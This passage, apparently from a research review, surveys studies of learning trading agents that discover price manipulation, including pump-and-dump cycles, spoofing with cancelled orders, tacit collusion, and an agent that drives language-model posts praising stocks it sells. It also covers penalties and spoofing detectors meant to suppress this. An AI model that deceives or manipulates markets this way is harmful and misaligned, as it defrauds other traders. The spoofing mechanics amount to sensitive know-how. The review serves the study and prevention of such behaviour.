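Several speculators can profit from a weaker response by momentum traders than a lone speculator needs. Ohashi describes "support buying", in which a second speculator buys exactly when the first sells, so that the sale does not push the price down. A third then supports the second, and so on. If a trade's immediate and permanent effects on the price are equal, every speculator in the chain profits, however weakly the momentum traders respond. But the chain needs a new buyer in every period, and a lone agent trained against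 fixed traders has no other speculator to buy when it sells.

To profit from concave impact, the agent has to make many small purchases and a few large sales, but other traders don't have to react. To profit from trend followers, it has to cause a price rise that they notice, then sell while they are still buying. The agent can therefore learn only the first strategy in a simulation without reactive traders, and only the second in one with trend followers and proportional impact.

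### A simulation with both

*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) combines the two sources in one market. One large institution trades with 20,000 small investors, most of whom tend to buy after the price has risen over the past five days. Price impact follows a square-root law. An evolutionary search, again not reinforcement learning, adjusts the 530 parameters of a small neural network that decides how much the institution buys and sells each day.

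The trained institution repeated the same cycle about nine times in 2,000 trading days. It bought heavily for about 26 days, pushed the price up for 38, sold gradually for 130 and waited for 28. During the push it bought and sold at the same time, a practice called wash trading. Wash trading raised the price under the simulator's rules, but the cycles continued when the researchers removed that effect. The average return over 20 test runs was 37.7%.

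The first reward included a bonus for completing cycles, which could explain why the network produced them. Zhou and colleagues therefore retrained the network on its final portfolio return alone. It still produced 6 to 11 cycles, and its realized profit rose from 43% to 51%. This is better evidence than the DDPG experiment that a network can discover the pattern on its own, because the reward no longer directly favored cycles.

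To find out where the profit came from, they retrained the institution with five strengths of herding. Average profit ranged from 41% to 53% and did not rise with herding. In a simplified set of equations, removing the small investors' demand reduced the price swings only from 2.27% to 2.17%. But the institution's orders in the main setting were about 140 times as large as the small investors' combined demand, so herding could hardly have mattered there. The result therefore does not contradict Mizuta or Ohashi.

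The claim in the title, that square-root impact is necessary, also comes from the simplified equations. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the square root with proportional impact, the lasting cycle disappeared. They explain that the price then responds too weakly to small orders to overcome its tendency to return to its starting level. By the same reasoning, a steeper proportional response might bring the instability back. The paper's abstract also says that proportional impact makes the market of small investors stable, which contradicts the main text, where that market is unstable at moderate levels of herding.

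A lasting cycle is also different from a profit. Zhou and colleagues found that trained institutions made money even with too little capital to sustain a cycle in the equations, which replace the trained network with a simple trading rule. The direct test would be to retrain the institution under proportional impact, once with strong herding and once with none. If Ohashi's model is a good guide, the institution should learn to manipulate the price only when herding is strong.

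## Rewards for trading profit alone: orders placed to mislead

An agent that pushes a price up by buying shares pays more for each purchase than the price just before it. An unfilled order costs almost nothing, and if other traders react to it, the agent can raise the price without buying anything and then sell shares it already owns. This tactic, called spoofing, can therefore increase trading profit even if price impact is proportional and nobody follows price trends.

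### How an unfilled order earns money

A spoofer who owns shares posts a large buy order, sells to traders who mistake the order for real demand and raise their bids, and then cancels it. The order sits slightly below the highest bid so that other traders' bids trade first.

A trader can use the same trick to buy cheaply. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a chart of an alleged case, lasting 0.6 seconds, from a 2013 notice by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Large sell orders drove the price down until the trader's real buy order was filled. The trader then replaced the sell orders with large buy orders, which drove the price up, and sold.

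The main risk is that somebody fills the misleading order. Suppose a trader owns 100 shares and posts a false bid for 1,000, which raises the price by 5 cents and gains the trader $5. If a sudden wave of selling fills the bid and the trader loses 10 cents a share reselling the stock, the accident costs $100. One accident in every 21 attempts would wipe out the profit. Accidents are expensive even when they are rare, because the false order has to be large to mislead anyone.

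### Only traders who read the book can be misled

Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, an earlier paper with the same main title, populated a simulated market with zero-intelligence traders, which ignore the order book, and traders who read it. The readers use a method called heuristic belief learning, which estimates from recent orders how likely a bid at each price is to succeed:

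chance of buying at price P = successes / (successes + failures)

Successes are past bids at or below P that traded, plus offers to sell at or below P. Failures are bids at or above P that found no seller. The trader picks the price with the highest expected gain, which is the chance of trading times the profit from the trade.

Suppose a unit is worth 100,200 to a trader. The trader has seen five successes and five failures for a bid of 99,900, so its expected gain is 50% of 300, or 150. A bid of 100,000 has seven successes and three failures, so its expected gain is 70% of 200, or 140. The trader bids 99,900. A spoofer then posts an order to buy 200 units at 99,950, and nobody sells. The trader counts the 200 unfilled units as failures for the lower bid, which brings its total to 205. Its chance of success drops to 2.4%, and its expected gain falls to 7. The false order does not count against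 a bid of 100,000, because it is below that price, so the trader raises the bid by 100.

In the simulation, an unfilled order counts as a full failure only after 200 time steps, and as part of a failure before that. But the false order is so large that it counts as 20 failures after 20 steps, which is enough to change the decision in this example.

Wang and Wellman tested a hand-coded spoofer in markets of 28 and 65 traders. They ran each market twice with the same random numbers, once with the false order and once without. The false order raised the average price in every market where some traders read the order book. In the smaller markets, the rise was at most about 40 points on a price near 100,000. The false order had no effect in markets with only zero-intelligence traders. When both types were present, the book readers lost money and the zero-intelligence traders gained, because some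 of them sold to book readers who were bidding too much.

Traders could avoid being misled by ignoring the order book. When Wang and Wellman let them choose their strategies again with the spoofer present, fewer read the book, but some still did in most of the markets. The book remained useful despite the false order, and its readers lost little to spoofing. Before anyone changed strategy, their combined loss was less than 2% of the market's total gains from trade.

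Spoofing did not earn much either. In one version, the spoofer also bought the security below its long-run average value, waited 1,000 steps and sold above it. In the smaller markets, this earned 201.8 on average without a false order and 206.1 with one. In the larger markets, it earned 46.3 without and 50.5 with. An agent trained for profit in these markets would gain far more from learning to buy low and sell high than from learning to spoof.

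### When the designer supplies the manipulative action

Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, used the mathematics of reinforcement learning to study when misleading orders are a trader's best choice. The trader in their model aims to build up holdings of two futures contracts in a rising market. Each combination of holdings is a square on a small grid, and buying or selling a contract moves the trader to the next square. One square is blocked because too few people are trading one of the contracts. The trader can do nothing or choose among four trades, each with an honest version and a manipulative version that moves the block out of the way.

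Each completed trade costs 1, and reaching the target square pays 1. The published results make sense if the target pays 1 at every later step too, which makes it worth 20 on arrival with the paper's discount factor of 0.95. If it paid only once, a trader next to the block would do better to do nothing at all. From that square, the trader can reach the target in two trades by manipulating or in four by going around honestly:

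manipulative route: −1 − 0.95 + 0.95² × 20 = 16.1

honest route: −1 − 0.95 − 0.95² − 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ × 20 = 12.6

The researchers then added fines, raising the cost of a manipulative trade to as much as 4.53, and only honest trades remained optimal. By the arithmetic above, the break-even cost is 4.52. The fine has to grow with the prize, so if the target paid ten times as much, a manipulative trade would have to cost about 20.4. In the model, every manipulative trade incurs a fine. If regulators caught only one in ten, the fine would have to exceed 35 even for the original target.

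A general transaction fee has the opposite effect in this model. Doubling the cost of every trade would increase the advantage of the manipulative route from 3.5 to 5.3, because the honest route needs more trades.

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also made the effect of manipulative purchases on liquidity uncertain. Repeating such a purchase until it moves the block is worth about 14.4 if it works half the time, still more than the honest route, but only about 4.9 if it works one time in ten, which is less. The researchers still judged uncertainty less effective than fines, because manipulative trades remained among the best choices in many squares. Most of these trades went in the same direction as honest ones, through squares where the trader faced no shortage of liquidity.

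A second version of the model covers pinging, in which a fast trader places orders inside the spread and cancels them almost at once to find large hidden orders. Its legal status is less clear than that of spoofing. The trader cannot see whether hidden orders exist, so it acts on a belief formed from signals that can mean different things in different squares. When pinging and honest orders cost the same, pinging was optimal after every signal and an honest order was equally good after only one, probably because an honest order does not help if the path turns out to be blocked. The researchers eliminated pinging by raising its cost to as much as 4.91, slightly more than for spoofing.

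These results show when manipulation is profitable under the model's assumptions, but not whether an agent would discover it. The researchers included deception in the list of actions and calculated the best policy with value iteration, which requires full knowledge of how each action changes the market. They also acknowledge that they chose grids on which manipulation could be optimal, and that it may not be optimal on more complex ones.

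In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a spoofer using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used deep reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each time the spoofer enters the market, it posts a false bid for 200 units just below the highest bid, and a real offer to sell one unit. The researchers fixed the size and position of the false bid, and the spoofer learned only what price to ask for the unit it was selling.

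The choice of selling price matters because traders who read the order book see that order too. If the price is low, they infer that low bids will succeed, which counteracts the false bid. In the simulations, a hand-coded spoofer that asked for 1 more than the security's estimated value lowered the average price. The best fixed markup the researchers found ranged from 10 in the most liquid market to 140 in the least liquid. The agent thus learned to profit from a deception that the researchers had supplied. Tsaknaki and colleagues likewise point to earlier work in which the model assumes the manipulation, so the agent does not have to learn it.

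### Spoofing assembled from ordinary orders

In Byrd's 2022 experiment, no action is deceptive by itself. The market contains 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 value traders and 10 fast traders. The value traders buy when the price is below their estimate of the stock's worth and sell when it is above. The fast traders forecast short-term price moves from the balance of orders in the book. The learning agent uses Q-learning, and its reward, as described earlier, is realized gains and losses minus a small charge per request. Spoofing takes more requests than ordinary buying and selling, so the charge slightly discourages it.

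Before training the agent, Byrd checked that both honest trading and spoofing could be profitable with the available observations and actions. A fixed rule for honest trading earned an average of $517 a day, and a fixed rule for spoofing earned $48,627.

Byrd then trained a restricted agent whose only actions were to buy immediately, sell everything or do nothing. It trained for ten simulated days and traded for ten more, and Byrd repeated the experiment ten times. The version Byrd chose for later experiments earned $405 a day. It lost money on 5% of days, by an average of $195.

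The unconstrained agent could also post a bid below the current price, cancel its open orders, or replace an old bid with a new one. Byrd set the size of these bids and tested six sizes. The table shows average daily profit in dollars, and the last column shows the combined losses of all ten book readers.

| Size of bid | Learning agent | Fastest book reader | Each other book reader | All ten book readers |
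|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 750 | 23,644 | 63,851 | −118,565 | −1.0 million |
| 1,000 | 100,450 | 20,455 | −293,520 | −2.6 million |
| 1,250 | 119,480 | −73,265 | −499,619 | −4.6 million |
| 1,500 | 120,997 | −101,012 | −546,697 | −5.0 million |
| 2,000 | 96,195 | −143,260 | −614,292 | −5.7 million |
| 2,500 | 61,764 | −214,718 | −756,587 | −7.0 million |

With the restricted agent in the market, the ten readers together lost only about $14,000 a day. When the unconstrained agent was present, the zero-intelligence traders and the value traders both made money on average, so the agent's profit must have come from the readers, directly or indirectly. But the agent kept only 1% to 4% of the readers' losses. The rest went to the 1,000 zero-intelligence and value traders, who ignored the book and, as in Wang and Wellman's market, benefited from the mistakes of traders who read it.

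The agent's behavior also resembled spoofing. A detector that Byrd trained on the orders of a hand-coded spoofer gave the agent an average score of 0.755 out of 1, compared with 0.842 for the fixed spoofing rule and 0.000 for the honest rule. The score measures resemblance, so it is weak evidence alone, but the readers' very large losses also suggest spoofing.

On rare days, the unconstrained agent suffered very large losses. Byrd suggests that other traders had accidentally filled its misleading bids. That could also explain why the agent's profit fell at the largest sizes while the readers' losses kept growing, since a larger bid leaves the agent with more unwanted shares if it is filled. Ten days of training may be too few to learn about such accidents. If one happened every 50 days on average, an agent would have about an 82% chance of finishing training without one.

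The comparison between the two agents does not show which of the three extra actions mattered. Byrd (2025) says the finding depends on permission to cancel orders, but the restricted agent also could not post a waiting bid. An agent that could post bids but never withdraw them would be a better test of cancellation. Some of the extra profit may also have come from sources other than spoofing. Agents that Byrd guided away from spoofing still earned about $20,000 a day with the full set of actions, either from ordinary bids or from spoofing that the detector missed.

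### How much help did the agent have?

The agent had to put the strategy together itself, but it had only six actions to choose from. The basic sequence is to buy, post a bid, sell and cancel the bid, which an agent choosing at random would produce about once in 1,300 tries. A spoofer needs to keep a false bid close to the market price, and the agent can do this with a single action that replaces an old bid with a new one. One of its yes-or-no observations is whether the market has moved since it placed an unfilled order, so it can tell when to replace the bid.

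Byrd also chose the size and price of the bids. An agent that had to choose them itself would have had to search longer, but it probably could still have found profitable ones. All six sizes were profitable, and in tests with the hand-coded spoofer, placing the false bids three or eight price levels deep made no difference. Much smaller bids might not have worked, because the book readers reacted less to them.

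The size of the payoff probably helped the agent learn to spoof more than the short list of actions did. Byrd's fixed spoofing rule earned 94 times as much as the honest one, whereas a false order raised profits by only about 2% to 9% in Wang and Wellman's markets. A learning agent can easily detect a gain as large as Byrd's through trial and error, but random variation could hide the smaller gain for a long time.

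The agent was also faster than the book readers. Its messages took 33 nanoseconds to reach the exchange, while theirs took at least 21,000, so it could cancel a bid well before they could respond to a change in the market. Speed also helped spoofers in simulations by Gu and colleagues. Those that could update their orders about every 50 time steps earned 13% to 35% more than those that had to wait about 167 steps, and other traders filled fewer of the faster spoofers' false bids.

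The least realistic part of Byrd's market is that the book readers cannot change their strategy, even when most of them are losing hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. A real trading firm would stop or change its method long before that, and the spoofer's profits would shrink. Even without a spoofer, nine of the ten book readers lost money on average. Similar book readers also lost money against the real Nasdaq orders in Byrd's 2025 simulator, although they did better than the other simple traders. García Arenas's Nasdaq estimates suggest that real traders respond to imbalances in the book, but they don't suggest that traders would keep responding to false imbalances while losing this much money.

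Warlick's *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders*, a 2024 follow-up student project that Byrd supervised, gives some evidence that the result does not depend on Q-learning's small table. Warlick replaced the table with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action and can take in exact prices. The network also learned to spoof when it could place and cancel limit orders, but it often learned to make money without spoofing. Warlick suggests this may be because it could detect market patterns that the table missed. The project summary does not report how often each outcome occurred. If honest strategies become more profitable as agents observe more, the original agent's crude view of the market may have caused some of its spoofing.

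Later work has added little direct evidence. Byrd's 2025 paper mentions using the new simulator to study deep reinforcement-learning agents that spontaneously learn to spoof, but its experiments do not test for spoofing. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) reviews this research and concludes that spoofing by trading agents "arises often". Its examples include Byrd's experiment, but also a model that other researchers had trained to disguise spoofing as market making. That model shows that software can carry out and conceal manipulation, but not that an agent rewarded only for profit will learn to manipulate.

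## Profit-seeking agents that post messages or trade against other learners

A false order misleads only traders who read the order book. Many traders also read social media, so an agent that can post there can influence them that way too, without incurring trading costs. An agent may also face other learning agents, which adapt to what it does. In both situations, an agent can learn new behavior even though its reward function stays the same.

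### A trader that also writes posts

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a trading agent control of a language model. The agent learns with TD3, a refinement of DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. About every 30 seconds, it observes its holdings, its open orders and recent snapshots of the order book, then outputs two numbers. One sets how many shares to buy or sell, and the other is a sentiment between −1 and 1. The agent can never own or owe more than 1,000 shares.

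The simulator turns the sentiment into words such as "extremely negative" and passes them, with the latest orders, to Llama 3.2, a small language model made by Meta. Llama writes a post in the voice of a stock analyst who feels that way. The sentiment doesn't have to match the agent's own trades, so the agent can praise a stock while selling it.

The reward is the percentage change in the market value of the agent's portfolio since its last action. It includes no bonus for posting and no penalty for posting something false, so a post can raise the reward only by changing what others do.

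A second trader reads the posts and follows a fixed rule. About once a minute it takes a random sample of recent posts, and another language model labels each one negative, neutral or positive, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The trader adds up the confidence for each label and predicts that the price will move in line with the label that has the highest total. Suppose the sample contains three positive posts with confidences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and two negative ones with 0.9 and 0.8. The negative total is 1.7 and the positive total is 1.5, so the trader predicts a fall. One more positive post with a confidence above 0.2 would reverse the prediction.

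Byrd ran both traders in a replay of Nasdaq orders for nine securities on five days, 180 times without posts from the learning agent and 180 times with them. Average profit per run was:

| | Agent does not post | Agent posts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Learning agent | $533 | $803 |
| Sentiment trader | −$17 | −$20 |

Posting raised the agent's average profit by about 50%, with gains in seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to steer the sentiment trader, although the agent's only instruction was to maximize its reward.

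The profits support this less firmly than the average suggests. The agent made $270 more per run, but the sentiment trader lost only about $2.50 more. Almost all of the extra profit therefore came from the replayed orders, and Byrd does not trace how the posts could have produced it. The results also vary widely. If the runs are treated as independent, the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about $197 for the difference, so the gain is only 1.4 standard errors above zero. Comparing the same day with and without posts might give a clearer answer.

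Byrd infers the steering from profits and says only that the agent "potentially executes" a pump-and-dump. More direct evidence would show whether the agent posted praise while it owned shares and then sold them. A useful control would be an agent that posts equally often but with random sentiment.

Both experiments also tested the agent on the hour of trading it had trained on. In an earlier test without the sentiment trader, the agent averaged more than $500 in its training hour but only $20 in a half-hour later that day. Much of what it learned was probably specific to the training hour, and nobody has shown that posting messages would be profitable on unfamiliar data. The sentiment trader also could not learn to rely less on the feed. Byrd suggests replacing it with a learning trader to find out how much manipulation it would take before that trader ignored the posts.

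One of the agent's posts described a sale of 10,000 shares that never happened. The trading agent controls only the tone of a post and does not receive the text. A language model writes the text and gets no reward from the price. Together, the two programs can produce a false statement that benefits the trader, even though neither connects the falsehood with the profit. *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (Byrd, 2025), a paper for a November conference on AI in finance, continues this line of work.

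### Restraint shared by several traders

Traders who share a market can also raise their profits by trading less. Suppose two traders learn that an asset will soon pay $12 more than its current price. Each unit they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| Units bought | Price rise | Profit of trader A | Profit of trader B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both buy 4 | $8.00 | $16.00 | $16.00 |
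| Both buy 3 | $6.00 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| A buys 4.5, B buys 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 | $13.50 |

Buying four units each is the competitive outcome, because neither trader can earn more by changing only its own order. Buying three each gives the highest joint profit, but each trader can then earn more in the short run by buying more. Trader A gains $2.25 by doing this once. If trader B responds by buying four units in every later period, A's best response is also to buy four, and A earns $2 less per period than if both had kept buying three. The threat of this response deters A from buying more if A's discount factor γ is above about 0.53.

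Under restraint, the price rises by $6 instead of the $8 it would under competition, which leaves it further from the asset's value. But unlike a pump-and-dump, which moves the price too far, restraint doesn't push the price away from that value or give a false impression of demand. The distinction matters when reading Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, presented to the European Central Bank's forum in 2026, because it covers one study of restraint and one of manipulation.

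*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies restraint in a market with several Q-learning agents. Each agent observes an asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, and its reward is its own trading profit. Other investors trade at random or ignore news about the asset's value, and a market maker sets the price. Every asset pays out at the end of one period, so an agent cannot pump and dump by buying now and reselling later at a higher price.

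The agents earned profits above the competitive level without communicating. When there was little random trading, the last price revealed whether someone had bought too much. In the example, a price of $7.50 instead of $6 would reveal this. The agents learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price response and aggressively after a strong one, so a trader that abandoned cautious trading faced tougher competition in the next period.

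When random trading was heavy, prices revealed too little for this to work, but the agents still held back because of a flaw in how they learned. If a large order does badly because random buyers happened to push up the price, the agent lowers its estimate for large orders and stops placing them, so it never finds out that it was unlucky. If a large order does well by luck, the agent repeats it and soon corrects the estimate. The errors that survive are therefore mostly the ones that make large orders look bad. Goldstein calls the low-noise result "artificial intelligence" and this one "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels of noise, the agents did not reach a collusive outcome.

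Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which the researchers say is absent. The objection is strongest for the high-noise result, where the agents do not even punish each other.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment directly. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively for a single period, and compared its rival's behavior in both versions. Their Q-learning traders had moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to the joint optimum, yet the rival did not respond, and the forced deviation was profitable. Agents trained to care only about the current period traded even less aggressively, even though the threat of later punishment could not affect them. The restraint disappeared when Tran and Yu also updated the agents' estimates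 for orders the agents had not placed, which suggests that the learning flaw caused it.

With very little noise, the rival did respond, but too weakly to make the deviation unprofitable. This does not refute the low-noise finding of Dou and colleagues, because their theory requires many investors who ignore the news, and Tran and Yu's market has none. Without such investors, informed traders have to trade cautiously anyway to avoid revealing what they know.

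### Traders that push the price together

In the study of manipulation, the agents traded an asset they could resell, in a market with trend followers, who buy when the price rises. The agents also had a planning module, which let them anticipate how their current trades would affect later conditions. After good news, they bought heavily, drove the price above the asset's value and then sold together, at the trend followers' expense. Goldstein reports that ordinary Q-learning agents, which only react to past results, behaved differently.

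Mizuta's algorithm found a pump-and-dump while acting alone, and García Arenas's two market makers learned to share the work of tilting an order book. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes why a joint price push is harder to sustain than shared restraint. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each agent would do better to sell before the others. If one sells early enough to stop the price from rising much, the others have little means of punishing it. When trend following was strong, the paper's agents overcame both problems with rules that depended on how the price had moved so far.

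It is unclear how much having several learners contributes to the manipulation. A lone agent faces no risk of a rival selling first, so it might manipulate the price more easily, or it might be too small to start a trend. Goldstein's account includes no result for a single trader in the same market and no figures for the profits from manipulation. The comparison with ordinary Q-learning suggests that planning matters, but testing the same agents without the trend followers would be just as informative.

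Goldstein argues that such experiments are "quite credible" as a guide to real markets because algorithms, unlike people, do not know whether they are in a laboratory. This addresses the concern that the agents might behave differently when observed, but the simulated market might still respond differently from a real one, as it did when Coletta and colleagues' agent learned to exploit their simulator's errors.

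### Does a profit reward add anything to a profit instruction?

A trader built on a language model can be told to seek profit without further training. Tran and Yu gave several models a plain description of the market and the results of up to 30 previous periods, and told them to maximize total profit. The models earned no more than competitive profits, and none punished a rival for trading aggressively unless told to.

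One reason is that most of the models hardly adjusted their orders to the market. If the amount of random trading doubles, each order moves the price half as much, and the best order is twice as large. The models that did not reason before answering raised their orders by only about 2% to 27%, so they could look very competitive in one market and collusive in another while following almost the same rule.

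The researchers then trained small models with profit as the reward, using GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same situation and makes the better ones more likely. Qwen3-0.6B, an open model, trained against copies of itself. It learned to set its order size equal to the asset value given in its instructions, so a value of 1.46 led to an order for 1.46 units.

The model's habit of ordering an amount equal to the value was very profitable in a market with a lot of random trading. The best joint strategy there was to order 1.06 times the value, and the competitive strategy was to order 1.41 times, so the habit came close to the joint optimum by coincidence. The two copies of the model earned about 15% more than competitive profits. But the model placed the same orders when it traded alone, and neither copy reacted when the other deviated. A separate run learned the same habit in a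 market with half as much random trading. The competitive order there was only 0.71 times the value, and by the study's profit formula each copy would earn about a quarter of the competitive profit.

The profit reward replaced the model's original behavior with a fixed rule. Further training could not correct this because GRPO updates a model by comparing attempts within a group, which provides no signal when every attempt gives the same answer. A larger version of the model ended up near the competitive outcome.

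Tran and Yu found that what a model learned also depended on the rivals it met. In a separate market where two firms set prices for customers, Qwen3-0.6B learned to keep its price high against a rival that copied its last price, and to match the cuts of a rival that often undercut it. When each model was paired with a copy of itself, both pairs charged high prices and earned about the same. The researchers then forced one model in each pair to cut its price by 10%. Models trained against the copying rival did not react, so the cut was profitable. Models trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut, which made it unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

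A price war would have earned even more profit against the undercutting rival, because it stopped the undercutting for ten periods. None of the language models learned this strategy without help. In each run, Qwen3-0.6B tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a price cut. When the researchers inserted a price war into every tenth response, the model learned to use the strategy. Q-learning agents that tried every price learned it in 49 of 50 runs, though they needed about 30 times as much experience.

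A profit reward can therefore strengthen only the strategies that an agent tries often enough, and this limit may also apply to manipulation. A table-based agent that acts at random will eventually try a short sequence of misleading orders. A language model might almost never try one, or might try one early because its training data described the tactic. Tran and Yu did not test manipulation and trained only small models, so their results do not show whether larger models would manipulate markets.

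### Behavior written into the reward

Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, took the opposite approach and designed a reward for each type of trader they wanted to study. Their agents choose whether to be fully invested, half invested or not invested in a cryptocurrency. The basic reward is

(position × next return − trading cost × change in position) / volatility − penalty for being invested in a crash

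The "manipulator" also receives a turnover bonus, equal to κ × the size of the change in its position, and gives more weight to immediate rewards. The "herd-follower" instead receives a trend-following bonus, equal to κ × (position − 0.5) when the price has been rising and κ × (0.5 − position) when the price has been falling.

Suppose that trading costs 0.1% and volatility is 1%. Moving from uninvested to half invested then lowers the manipulator's reward by 0.05. If κ is 0.2, the bonus for the same move is 0.10. The agent gains 0.05 each time it buys or sells this amount, even if the price never changes, so it will learn to keep moving in and out of the market. The herd-follower's bonus depends only on past prices, so with the same κ, that agent collects 0.1 for being fully invested after a rise, whether or not the rise continues.

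Aldridge and colleagues call the manipulator a stylized proxy for wash trading and front-running (trading ahead of other people's orders). Real wash trading creates false volume to mislead other traders. The agent learns to trade rapidly, but it cannot manipulate the market, because it trades at recorded prices that its orders cannot affect and no other trader is there to see its volume.

In the pilot, manipulators had the fewest periods of stress but the longest ones, while herd-followers had frequent, short ones. Stress means an hour in which the strategy itself lost more than 2%, so the result does not show that manipulators destabilize markets. The researchers also ran training only once per setting and judged the results by looking at charts. They present the finding as a source of hypotheses and acknowledge that their agents have no price impact. They suggest that regulators should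 watch for abnormal turnover, but supporting this would require evidence from a market in which turnover affects other people.

Rewarding an agent directly for a known behavior can still help produce examples of it, for instance to test a surveillance system, but it cannot show that a profit-seeking agent would adopt that behavior. A turnover bonus rewards the agent even when its trading loses money and influences nobody. Byrd's posting agent, by contrast, received no reward for praising a stock, so it could benefit from doing so only through another trader's orders.

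Retraining without the bonus can separate the two cases if the agent's orders move the price and other traders can respond. When Zhou and colleagues retrained without their bonus for completed trading cycles, the cycles continued. Aldridge and colleagues' manipulator traded in a market whose price stayed the same, so without its turnover bonus, it would only have lost money to trading costs by moving in and out.

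## Penalties and reward shaping

A designer can add a penalty to the reward as easily as a bonus. The penalty will stop an agent from manipulating prices only if it outweighs the gain from manipulation and the agent encounters it during training.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose that manipulation earns G more than honest trading and brings a penalty F with probability p. An agent that maximizes its expected reward has a reason to stop only if

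pF > G

If the gain from manipulation, G, is 100 and the chance of detection, p, is 1%, the penalty must exceed 10,000 to make manipulation unprofitable on average. Doubling the chance of detection raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the penalty itself.

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues fined every manipulative trade in their grid model, so p was 1. In their 2020 model of a trader selling 30 shares, Cartea and colleagues instead charge an expected fine, which already includes the chance of detection, for every second the trader misleads the market. Without a fine, misleading orders raised the trader's revenue by $12.13. With an expected fine of 2.7 cents a second, the trader still used them and took in $7.07 more than an honest seller, before paying the fine. At 4 cents a second, the trader stopped using misleading orders completely. If the authorities caught only 1% of the misleading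 seconds, they would have to charge $4 for each one they caught to make the expected fine 4 cents.

In both models the trader knows the fine, whereas a learning agent has to discover it. A penalty of 20,000 with a 1% chance of detection costs 200 on average, enough to outweigh a gain of 100. But an agent that manipulates 50 times during training has about a 61% chance of never paying the penalty, and would then learn that manipulation is profitable. In a simulation, the designer can avoid this by subtracting 200 from the reward for each manipulation, which is the same average penalty.

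Delay also weakens a penalty. Byrd notes that breaking a financial regulation may lead to punishment only years later. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a $1 million fine that arrives 1,000 steps after the offense counts for about $43. The training penalty therefore has to come soon after the action it punishes.

Some designers rely on a general trading charge. In *An Impulse Control Approach to Market Making in a Hawkes LOB Market*, Jain, Firoozye and colleagues (2025) used neural networks to solve the equations for the best market-making strategy in a simulated order book. The result was a pump-and-dump strategy that bought aggressively at the start and sold slowly afterwards, even though the objective included an inventory penalty. On average it made almost no money. They then trained an agent with reinforcement learning, adding a charge of 0.01% and removing market orders. Because they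 made all these changes at once, it is unclear whether the charge helped. In the published formula, the charge applies only to shares the agent still holds at the end, so an agent that pushed the price up and sold everything before then would pay nothing.

### Subtracting from the reward or scaling it down

Suppose that a detector gives each sequence of orders a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means almost certain manipulation. The designer can subtract a penalty in proportion to the score, or scale the reward down:

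subtraction: r − F × score

scaling: r × (1 − score)

If manipulation earns 100, honest trading earns 5 and the score is 0.9, scaling leaves the manipulator with 10, still twice the honest reward. The score would have to exceed 0.95 for honest trading to earn more. Even a score of 1 only reduces the reward to zero, so scaling never turns a profitable manipulation into a loss. Subtracting a penalty can do so, and with F = 200 the manipulator ends up with −80.

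With scaling, the designer doesn't need to know how profitable manipulation is. If the gain grows from 100 to 1,000, the subtracted penalty of 180 removes only 18% of it, while scaling still removes 90%.

However, scaling must not apply to losses. A loss of 100 with a score of 0.9 would shrink to 10, which would penalize failed manipulation less than failed honest trading. Byrd avoids this by scaling only the reward for profitable sales. A manipulative strategy that sometimes loses money therefore has its losses counted in full, and its total reward can become negative even though the reward for a profitable sale never does.

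### Teaching a network to recognize spoofing

Byrd's 2022 study, in which an unguided agent learned to spoof, also tested whether guidance during training could prevent spoofing. Because spoofing looks suspicious only as a sequence of orders, Byrd trained a neural network to recognize it from examples.

The examples came from simulations with a hand-coded spoofer. Byrd cut each trader's order history into blocks of 20 actions and labeled every block from the spoofer as spoofing, unless the spoofer was running in an honest mode that left out the misleading orders. This produced about 2.6 million blocks, 3.2% of them labeled as spoofing. The final detector uses only whether each action places or cancels an order and whether that order is to buy or to sell. On about 520,000 blocks kept out of training, it missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms.

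This near-perfect result shows that the detector can pick out one particular program from the other simulated traders, which may be an easy task. Another version used only the order of placements and cancellations, yet made only 18 misses and 556 false alarms. The detector also gave high scores to the unguided learning agent, which was not in its training data, so it can recognize some spoofing by other traders. But it ignores quantities, so a bid for one share counts the same as a bid for 2,500. Its score therefore measures how closely a sequence resembles the hand-coded spoofer's, but not how much the orders could mislead anyone.

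### Two ways to use the detector

Byrd's first method is reward shaping, which means changing the reward during training to steer what the agent learns. When the agent sells at a profit, its reward becomes

r × (1 − score of its last 20 actions)

A $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 is then worth $100. This also lowers the agent's value estimates for the orders that led up to the sale.

The other method, action reranking, leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses. Byrd's agent normally selects each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is its estimate of the action's long-term reward. With reranking, the program adds each possible action to the recent history, asks the detector for a score, and replaces e^Q with

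e^(Q × (1 − score))

Suppose one action has a Q of 3 and another a Q of 1. The agent normally chooses the first about 88% of the time. If the detector gives the first a score of 0.9 and the second a score of 0, that drops to 33%, and even with a score of 1 for the first, it is still 27%. Like scaling the reward, reranking pulls the value of a suspicious action towards zero but never below it. If the only alternative had a Q of −1, the agent would choose the suspicious action 73% of the time even with a score of 1.

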